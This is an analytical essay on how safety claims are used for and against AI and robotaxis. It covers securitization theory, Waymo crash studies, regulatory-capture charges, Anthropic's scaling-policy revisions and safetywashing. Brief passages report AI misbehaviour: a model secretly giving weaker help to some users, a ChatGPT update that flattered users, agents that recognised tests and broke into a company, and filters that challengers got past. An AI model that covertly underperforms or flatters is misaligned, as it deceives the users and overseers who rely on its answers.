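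Any of this work could take longer than six weeks, or even two years. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied by January, which leaves the company to judge its own work. An embedded evaluator could make that judgement more credible, but only if Anthropic had said beforehand what result would be good enough.

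## Safety as a reason to resist or restrict technology

People who want to slow AI down appeal to safety, and so do taxi drivers who want to keep driverless cars off the road. Such an appeal may be a sincere warning, a way of protecting an income, or both. Political scientists and economists have developed several ways to analyse these appeals without guessing what the speaker privately believes.

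### How safety claims work in public

**Securitization.** In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed securitization theory to explain how an issue leaves ordinary politics. Someone declares that the issue threatens the survival of something people value, such as a nation, and that only exceptional measures can save it. The issue leaves ordinary politics only if the audience agrees. A government can then do things that people would normally reject, such as suspending rights or acting in secret.

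The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found, made such a declaration in *The Problem* (2025). *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares that text with Andreessen's manifesto and with the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harm to marginalised people. MIRI writes that artificial superintelligence "will be able to destroy us". It wants to protect humanity, and the exceptional measure it proposes is an international "off switch" for AI development.

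The audience for warnings about AI has mostly declined to treat it as an emergency. Governments responded with testing institutes and disclosure laws, which are ordinary political measures. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX". The Distributed AI Research Institute also wants people to refuse some technologies, but it appeals to justice for people AI already harms, which doesn't require emergency powers.

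Wæver generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, because an emergency leaves little room for argument. When Thiel warns about a ruler who promises "peace and safety", he is warning about successful securitization. But some threats to survival are real, so calling MIRI's statement securitization does not refute it.

**Baptists and bootleggers.** In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists wanted less drinking, which gave politicians a respectable reason for the laws. The bootleggers sold alcohol illegally and profited when the legal shops closed for the day.

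Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain scale. People who feared a catastrophe could support that on principle, and OpenAI could afford a licence more easily than a newcomer could. Altman added that the rules should not burden small companies. A scale threshold would exempt them, but it would not help a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. In an essay the following month, Andreessen applied Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" idea to AI, with AI executives as the bootleggers. The idea fits his own side equally well, since his firm invests in AI start-ups and people who sincerely value free innovation make the moral case against regulating them.

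The economist Albert Hirschman studied two centuries of arguments against reform in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) and found the same three again and again. Opponents argued that a reform would achieve the opposite of its aim (perversity), achieve nothing (futility), or endanger something valuable that people already had (jeopardy). Reformers made mirror-image arguments that disaster would follow if nobody acted, that history was on their side, and that new reforms would strengthen old ones.

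Critics of warnings about AI use all three arguments against reform. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) claims that protests against AI unintentionally feed the industry's hype and so strengthen its companies. The technology analyst Rob Enderle called a global pause practically impossible, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, said that Anthropic's campaigning was damaging start-ups.

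| Argument against a change | Example | Mirror image, in favour of a change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perversity: it will do the opposite of what its supporters want | Luccioni and LaCroix: protests against AI help AI companies | Doing nothing will bring disaster | MIRI: superintelligence could destroy humanity |
| Futility: it will make no difference | Enderle: a global pause is practically impossible | History is on our side | Kurzweil: these technologies "cannot be stopped" |
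| Jeopardy: it will endanger something valuable | Sacks: safety campaigning damages start-ups | New gains will strengthen old ones | Andreessen: intelligence and energy will drive each other upwards |

MIRI wants to change policy, and Kurzweil and Andreessen are defending a change in technology, so both sides of the AI dispute sometimes argue like reformers. Any of these arguments may be correct in a particular case, but Hirschman complained that people use them out of habit without checking the evidence. Robotaxis are a good case for checking a safety claim because they have now driven far enough for researchers to compare them with human drivers.

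### The fight over robotaxis

In August 2023 California regulators let Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department objected because robotaxis had got in the way of its crews more than 50 times that year. Taxi drivers and the Teamsters, a union that includes many professional drivers, also objected.

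Unlike the fire department, the drivers had an obvious commercial interest in the matter. In 2025 the Teamsters supported a proposal in Boston that would have required a trained person aboard every autonomous vehicle. Such a rule would save one job per vehicle and remove most of the financial reason for building a robotaxi.

The rule may not add much safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) about cars that need constant human supervision, because the monotony wears down people's attention and many trust the technology too much. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver aboard, but federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone.

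The opponents were right to be wary of Cruise. In October 2023, another vehicle in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise did not fully report the crash to federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's permit that month, and General Motors later gave up the robotaxi service.

### What the crash data show

Waymo has a much better record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company's own researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It found the largest improvement in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes that injured someone were 96 per cent less frequent than among human drivers.

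Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a more independent comparison for IIHS, although it was still awaiting peer review when they posted it in July. The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report even serious crashes. The researchers dealt with this in four steps:

1. They removed duplicates from the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, which left 977 incidents involving vehicles from all companies.
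2. They dropped incidents that happened off public roads, happened under human control, or were not really crashes. Two more had no usable description, so 736 remained.
3. They read each company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no driver.
4. They divided those 64 crashes by Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles, and compared the result with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways.

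Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this reduction is 60 to 75 per cent.

The third step was subjective, but only a great many mistakes would overturn the result. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents at that stage, and the researchers set aside 308 of them as too minor, leaving 64. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 139 incidents to eliminate the difference.

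Some of the narrower findings are weaker. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but at the human rate only about 1.1 would be expected over 50 million miles, and there would be none about a third of the time by chance. It had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict, but three is far too few to show a difference either way. Its advantage was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. The human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and the suburbs, so the comparison may understate Waymo's advantage there.

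Injury figures need particular care because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, but about half of the Waymo cars in their reportable crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering every company that reports to the federal government, found that someone was hurt in 28 per cent of driverless crashes and 66 per cent of comparable human ones. The figure for driverless cars with people in them was 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the difference.

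The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model read them, and tested it on 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving vehicle had hit the other vehicle. The model recognised this in only 7, partly because it followed the company's framing. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but the IIHS researchers relied on the same kind of description.

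### What the data leave out

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for researchers to calculate a crash rate, so a good result for Waymo is weak evidence that its competitors are safe. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a fair benchmark for how people actually drive, but a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. EVwire reports that Waymo now says, based on its own calculation, that its cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 220 million miles.

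Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) lists problems that crash counts don't include, such as robotaxis blocking emergency vehicles, passing school buses or parking in bicycle lanes. It also cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15 per cent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars. Streetsblog, which campaigns for public transport, would rather have cities invest in buses and trains.

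Extra traffic could cancel some of the safety gain, but at Waymo's crash rate a robotaxi would have to drive more than three times as far as the car it replaced before total crashes rose. Robotaxis compare much less favourably if their passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, because drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers, according to an estimate quoted by Streetsblog.

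Waymo's cars are probably not more dangerous than the average driver on ordinary streets in the cities studied. Asking for proof in 2023 was still reasonable, because independent evidence was scarce and Cruise was less open than it should have been. The other objections may be good, but they need different remedies. A city can fine a company for blocking a fire engine, and it can help drivers who lose their jobs without claiming that the cars are dangerous.

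### Do AI companies profit from fear?

Many of the warnings about frontier AI come from its developers, whereas in San Francisco people outside the companies warned about the product. Some critics think the developers do this for profit. In October 2025 Sacks, who was also a venture capitalist, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means regulation that comes to serve the firms it regulates, often by keeping competitors out. According to Fudan University, after Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI that builds AI, Sacks suggested that the company wanted the government to protect it from cheaper open-source models.

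In September 2026 Vice-President Vance described AI companies as "begging the government to regulate them". He had made a similar complaint in Paris the year before. TechRadar took the headline of an opinion piece from the 2026 remark and complained that none of the executives who wanted to slow down had named a model that would arrive later as a result. Since then, however, OpenAI has cancelled a release and Anthropic has delayed training.

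The laws Anthropic has supported do not fit the charge of regulatory capture well. The California law on frontier developers, which it endorsed in September 2025, puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so they fall on Anthropic and not on start-ups. Amodei also replied to Sacks that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

The charge that safety rules favour large companies is more plausible for stricter rules such as licences and compulsory testing. If testing costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04 per cent of it on testing, while a company with $100 million spends 20 per cent. Exempting small companies would remove this disadvantage, but a small company may also build a dangerous model.

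A related charge is that AI companies use fear to market their products. Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Luccioni and LaCroix argue that a company which says its product could destroy civilisation is also advertising the product's power. They describe the result as an unusual moral panic, sociologists' term for public alarm far out of proportion to the harm. It is unusual because the industry's leaders direct the alarm at their own products, whereas in the classic cases the authorities direct it at a marginal group.

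This explains how fear could help the companies, but it does not show that fear has helped them overall or that they hoped it would. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves describe widespread opposition to AI, including temporary bans on new data centres in several places. Much of that opposition concerns electricity and water, but alarm about AI is unlikely to make the public more willing to accept data centres.

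The timing of Anthropic's stock market plans looks more suspicious. Fudan University notes that the company confidentially filed for a listing on 1 June 2026, shortly after investors had valued it at $965 billion. On 4 June it published its report discussing a coordinated slowdown or pause, and on 9 June it released two new models. Holger Mueller, a technology analyst, wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead or to slow its competitors while it caught up.

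A warning can impress investors, and Anthropic gave up little by proposing a pause that depended on foreign competitors joining. But a real pause would have reduced the growth that investors were paying for. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had also refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and said the government's response could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. Fudan University interprets this refusal as also part of the company's branding. If profitable and costly acts both count as marketing, no act could be evidence against the marketing theory.

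### The replies

The leaders of these companies were worried about AI before they had AI products to sell. Amodei took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky about the dangers in October 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In February 2015, ten months before he helped start OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This makes it very unlikely that they invented the fear as a sales technique. Business interests may still influence when they voice it and what they ask for.

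People with no AI product to sell have given similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for work on the methods behind modern AI, began warning about it in 2023, and Hinton left Google to do so. LeCun, who runs an AI company, is not worried. The researchers in AI Impacts' survey were mostly academics, and many of them were worried.

The supposed strategy would also be odd. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades playing down the dangers of their products, because customers avoid dangerous products and governments restrict them. A company that tells officials its product might kill everyone risks persuading them to ban it.

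Johnston looked instead at the people who make the accusations. The founder of the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies, he used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on Twitter. He identified dozens of accounts attacking safety advocates and sorted their posts into nine types of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", and another linked AI safety to the "woke left". All nine increased sharply after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups such as Leading the Future, which the industry funds.

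Johnston's evidence shows that people with money at stake helped spread the attacks. It is weaker evidence of coordination, because one dramatic resignation could have prompted them all to post at once. He selected accounts that were already promoting the attacks, so his sample cannot show what share of all critics have ties to the industry. He also found active critics with no known ties, and he acknowledges that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too.

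### Motive, truth and effect

Each side can therefore point to the other's financial interests. Doing so settles little, because a speaker's motive, the truth of a warning, and the effect of the rule it supports are separate matters.

A warning can be true even if whoever gives it stands to profit. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, resisted limits on them for years. In 1986 it began to support international limits, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. But CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol was a good treaty even though it suited DuPont.

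A sincere warning can also produce a rule that hurts small competitors. In 2007 Mattel recalled many toys because of lead paint. Parents were right to worry about the lead and wanted better testing, and Congress required independent laboratories to test children's products. Regulators then allowed Mattel to use its own laboratories, with safeguards, while people who made wooden toys at home faced testing bills larger than their profits. Congress eased the rules for small producers in 2011.

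Anthropic's motives, the truth of its warnings and the effect of a given rule each need separate evidence. To judge the motives, one can check whether Anthropic said the same things before it could profit from them and whether it accepts losses when it acts on them. Judging the warnings requires evidence that outsiders can examine, such as the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. A rule's effect depends on its wording, including who pays for tests and who may appeal. Sacks could be wrong about Anthropic's motives and still be right that a particular rule would hurt start-ups.

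### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Critics also object that even sincere warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI is causing now. In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

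*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises. One premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about the risk. It also questions why more investment would stop anyone from dealing with present harms. Another premise is that AI companies steer public discussion towards the future. The paper responds that companies also talk a lot about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

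Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect individuals in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

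Three groups of participants read five news headlines with short introductions, and a control group read none. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to human existence, another's about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, or how serious it would be.

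Reading about existential threats from AI raised people's ratings of its capacity to cause such threats by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm than the control group did. In the third experiment, all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them.

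One result supports the critics a little. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the rated seriousness of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many at the usual 5 per cent threshold would be expected to produce three or four false positives. After a correction for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

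The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not make people care less about bias or misinformation. But participants can rate every danger highly, while a parliament that spends a month on one bill has a month less for the others. Asking people to rank dangers would be a stricter test, since one can rise only if another falls. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, but their article reports the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

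Government actions offer mixed evidence for the critics' fears. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks rather than bias or freedom of speech. This is close to what the critics feared, though the government may have dropped bias for political reasons. Three months later the United States made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. Congress thus dealt with one present harm of AI first, and has yet to pass a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

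## Safety as a reason to build

Some of the people who fear AI most are building it, and they give safety as a reason. They argue that careful companies must stay at the front of the field, that frequent small releases are safer than a sudden leap, or that democracies must build advanced AI before China does. Others, such as Andreessen, fear AI much less and argue that people will die if it is delayed. All four arguments suit companies that want to grow, but that doesn't settle whether the arguments are right.

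### Careful developers at the frontier

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), dated 8 March, explains why people worried about AI would build it:

1. AI will probably keep improving quickly, and nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well.
2. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models.
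3. Safety researchers therefore need the most capable models, inside an organisation that puts safety first.
4. Such an organisation can also put new safety methods into real products quickly.

The second premise has held up fairly well, since models have only recently begun to recognise tests and break into companies. But researchers can study a frontier model without building one, as METR and Redwood Research did when they investigated OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's defenders can correctly reply that outsiders see only what a developer lets them see, but that is also an argument for a law that gives outsiders access.

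Anthropic admitted that safety research on large models might speed up dangerous technology. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for research, and released it only after other companies' public models had come closer to it. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders had led early investors and employees to expect it would not push the frontier. According to the post, Anthropic then pushed the frontier with Claude 3 Opus and later models without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. A company that has to stay at the frontier can hardly avoid pushing it, because its rivals respond to each new model.

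The founding document also mentioned a plan to limit this danger. Anthropic would publicly commit to developing models above a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) made that commitment in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September. The policy sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models that existed at the time. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone. Each higher level required stronger protections, and Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not provide them in time.

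Anthropic would test a model each time its effective computing power, which counts better training methods as well as more chips, grew fourfold. It aimed to set the warning threshold at about a sixth of the level it feared, so that a model crossing the threshold just after one test would face another before it became dangerous. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed itself to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe.

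Anthropic still presented its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February and dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The first is when Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. That commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Tougher protections, such as security against state-backed thieves,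 became recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If one pauses while the others continue, it argued, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an announcement the same day. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic added that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that no single company could achieve the best security on its own.

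Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next important thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the necessary protections ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models enough to have a similar effect. He thought Anthropic should not do this alone, and he said a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies. But he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

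### Why both sides cite the reversal

On Karnofsky's account, Anthropic removed the promise when keeping it was likely to become a heavy burden. Critics therefore cite the reversal as proof that a company's safety promises last only until they become a burden. Supporters of a halt conclude that only a law will work, and accelerationists can cite the same events as evidence that nobody can realistically stop alone.

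Defenders see the change as an honest correction. Williams and Freund compared the old and new policies for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, and argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise had been weaker than it looked. Since its second version, the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to think that openness was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still worry that other companies will use the reversal as an excuse, and that Anthropic mostly judges its own progress.

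Both readings are partly right, because Anthropic's founding case contained a conflict. The company said that careful developers must stay at the frontier, and then promised to stop if it could not make its models safe enough. It could do both only as long as its safeguards kept up or its rivals also stopped. When it expected neither, it chose to stay at the frontier, for the same reason it had given in its founding case.

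The case for founding Anthropic has held up better on influence. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its own within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed its example. California, New York and the European Union drew on these policies for their laws. However, Karnofsky developed the idea for the policies with METR, which trains no frontier models, so coming up with it did not require a frontier company, though it probably needed one to adopt it first.

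Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But outsiders cannot count on a company to pause when it has not promised to.

### Small steps and spare computers

Sam Altman made OpenAI's case for gradual release in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (24 February 2023). He argued that using a technology teaches people how it fails, that taking small steps keeps each failure smaller, and that a gradual transition gives governments and the public time to adapt.

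An example of this came in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users absurdly. People noticed almost at once, and the company withdrew the update within days. But the method works only for faults that users can see and survive. It could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents. A preference for small steps also does not imply that the steps should come quickly. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 by releasing it in four sizes over nine months, so that it could watch for misuse.

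The argument for speed also depends on a claim about computing power. If companies stop training while factories keep making chips, unused computing power piles up, and the first model trained after the pause can use all of it at once. Researchers call this a compute overhang. Altman thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive early and then progress slowly, partly because this would leave less of an overhang.

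If a company's computing power triples every year, as OpenAI says its own did in 2024 and 2025, then after a two-year pause the company could train with nine times as much as before, in one step instead of two threefold steps. This is a good reason to end a pause gradually. A regulator could allow three times the pre-pause amount in the first year after the pause and nine times in the second, so the steps would be no larger than without the pause, only later. Companies barred from training new models might also buy fewer chips. If computing power grew by only 50% a year during the pause, it would be 2.25 times as large at the end, a smaller jump than the usual tripling in one year.

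In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's chip production. Chips that companies use as they arrive do not create an overhang, so this is not strictly a contradiction. But the extra chips would make the overhang much larger if an accident ever forced everyone to stop.

### Getting there before China

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most careful version of the argument about China in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He argued that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage, that the Chinese government would use it to entrench dictatorship, and that the United States could stay ahead if it built quickly and protected its secrets. This is an argument about safety because he also assumed that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work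 on alignment at the most dangerous moment, whereas in a close race neither side would dare to slow down.

This premise has a gap, because no one company controls America's lead over China. If Anthropic is a year ahead of its Chinese competitors but only a month ahead of OpenAI, it can delay for only a month before OpenAI catches up. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy reflects this, since its commitment to delay while in the lead applies only if the company has no close competitor anywhere. American companies could use the national lead only by slowing down together, as Amodei proposes in his plan for pacing. Someone who wants to win the race for the sake of safety should therefore support a plan of this kind.

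Hyams (2026) calls the race argument "a self-serving con" in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for limits on AI. He cites an estimate that Chinese companies own about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and says that much of their progress comes from copying American models through distillation. He notes that the administration that warns of the race has reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China. Those sales are hard to reconcile with a fear of losing. China's small share of computing capacity suggests that there is time to slow down, although supporters of the race could answer that America leads because it kept building.

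The atomic bomb project shows that a programme begun as such a race can continue after the rival turns out to be far behind. Many of its scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left that December, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left on grounds of conscience.

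Cold War America also set safety limits while competing with the Soviet Union. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) discuss Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the atomic bomb who later helped found the study of technological risk. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought experts should measure risks and a democracy should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of using talk of an arms race and extinction to make that decision themselves, and to rush unreliable systems into military use. They add that such systems would give China weaknesses to exploit.

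The comparison makes the Cold War look somewhat more careful than it was. Starr's limit applied to power stations, while the weapons programme exposed people to fallout from open-air tests. But his example shows that a country can compete with a dangerous rival and still decide in advance how much risk it will accept. Version 3.0 calls for a "strong argument" from developers that the risk is contained, but doesn't specify how small the risk must be.

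### The lives that delay costs

Andreessen wrote in his manifesto of October 2023 that preventing life-saving AI from existing "is a form of murder" (quoted in Hyams). The argument assumes that AI will prevent many deaths, that slowing its development delays that benefit, and that whoever causes the delay is responsible for the people who die in the meantime.

The best evidence for Andreessen's reasoning concerns driverless cars. In a 2017 study for the RAND Corporation, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing such cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. In almost all their scenarios, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives over the following decades, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. The reasoning therefore works for a technology whose accidents are limited, whose safety record people can measure, and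 whose faults engineers can fix as they go.

The link between faster AI and fewer deaths is weaker in medicine. A better model may find promising drugs sooner, but doctors must still test them on patients, often for years. If hospitals are already running as many trials as they can, a model that arrives six months late may not delay any cures. The claim also covers "any" slowing of AI, although most AI systems have nothing to do with medicine. A government that slowed frontier models and paid for more drug trials might save more lives than one that did neither.

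Andreessen's use of the word "murder" is too broad. If failing to build something that would save lives is murder, then a company that uses its chips to write advertisements instead of searching for drugs is also guilty, and so is an investor who puts money into software instead of malaria nets. He also counts only the deaths that AI might prevent. A fair count would include the deaths it might cause, and the cures lost if a disaster led to a ban.

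### Safetywashing

Safetywashing, a word modelled on "greenwashing", means presenting ordinary product or capability work as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues used benchmark scores to detect it, but outsiders also need a way to judge what companies promise and do. They can ask whether a commitment requires the company to give anything up, whether anyone else can verify it, and whether it has ever stopped the company from doing something.

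In May 2025 Anthropic switched on filters against chemical and biological weapons for Claude Opus 4. According to the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the company's evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. The filters are smaller AI models that check requests and answers, and they block requests for help with weapons every day. An early version needed about 24 per cent more computing power and refused slightly more harmless requests. Karnofsky describes work across many departments, including handling complaints from customers whose requests were wrongly blocked. Anyone can test the filters by trying to get round them, and a few people succeeded in a public challenge in February 2025.

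The security measures that Anthropic introduced at the same time are harder to judge, because outsiders cannot try to steal the model. About a week before they took effect, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

OpenAI promised its superalignment team a fifth of its computing power. This would have been an expensive promise to keep, but the company reportedly did not keep it, and it dissolved the team within a year. OpenAI published no accounts that would have let outsiders check how much computing power the team received, and the promise is not known to have delayed any product. It attracted good publicity and, presumably, good researchers.

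The third check needs some care, because a safeguard that has never been triggered may be broken or may never have been needed. Anthropic's promise to pause never stopped a training run, but it did push the company to build its filters in time.

The hardest cases are measures that serve both safety and profit. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* gives an example from June 2026, when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model. Anthropic announced that Fable would secretly give weaker help to anyone using it to develop frontier language models. The company said it did not want to speed up developers who might lack its safeguards. But the measure also hindered competitors' work, and Anthropic lost almost nothing, since it affected about 0.03 per cent of use. After criticism, Anthropic agreed to tell users when it handed such requests to an older model.

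Stratechery argues that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe in their safety reasons, and that this is more worrying than cynicism because people convinced of their good intentions can justify almost anything. The checks are useful here because they do not require judging sincerity. A measure that burdens only competitors may still be good, but it is weak evidence that a company puts safety first.

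Khlaaf and Myers West describe a related practice they call "safety revisionism". They argue that AI developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from engineering and given them looser meanings. In engineering, a safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. A general-purpose chatbot has no single use, so a developer who borrows the term should state which uses the system is safe for.

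### From safety to security and opportunity

Governments changed their vocabulary too. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, France an AI Action Summit in 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in 2026. The British government published an *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025 and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February, three days after Vance's Paris speech about opportunity. That June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

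"Safety" covers accidents as well as attacks. Of the new words, "security" suggests an enemy, and "opportunity" leaves out danger altogether. A government that thinks mainly about security will look for terrorists and foreign spies who misuse AI, and may pay less attention to systems that go wrong by themselves.

The British institute's work changed only modestly when it was renamed. It dropped bias and freedom of speech and gained a team to study criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child abuse images. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that its work would not otherwise change, and it kept testing frontier models. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which suggests that it had not abandoned safety. Britain's more important retreat was on legislation. The government had promised in 2024 to bind the developers of the most powerful models by law,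 but it had introduced no bill when it renamed the institute.

More changed in the United States. A 2023 order by President Biden had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, months before the institute got its new name. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the renamed centre as a break with regulation and censorship. The centre kept testing models for cyber and biological dangers, but it also began assessing foreign competitors. In September 2025 it reported that models from China's DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones.

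The names are therefore a poor guide to what officials do. An institute can keep its researchers under a new title, and a government can abolish a reporting duty without renaming anything. But the change in priorities behind the names did affect companies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to impose safeguards on everyone by the time its models became really dangerous. When it rewrote its policy, it gave governments' turn towards competitiveness as one of its reasons.
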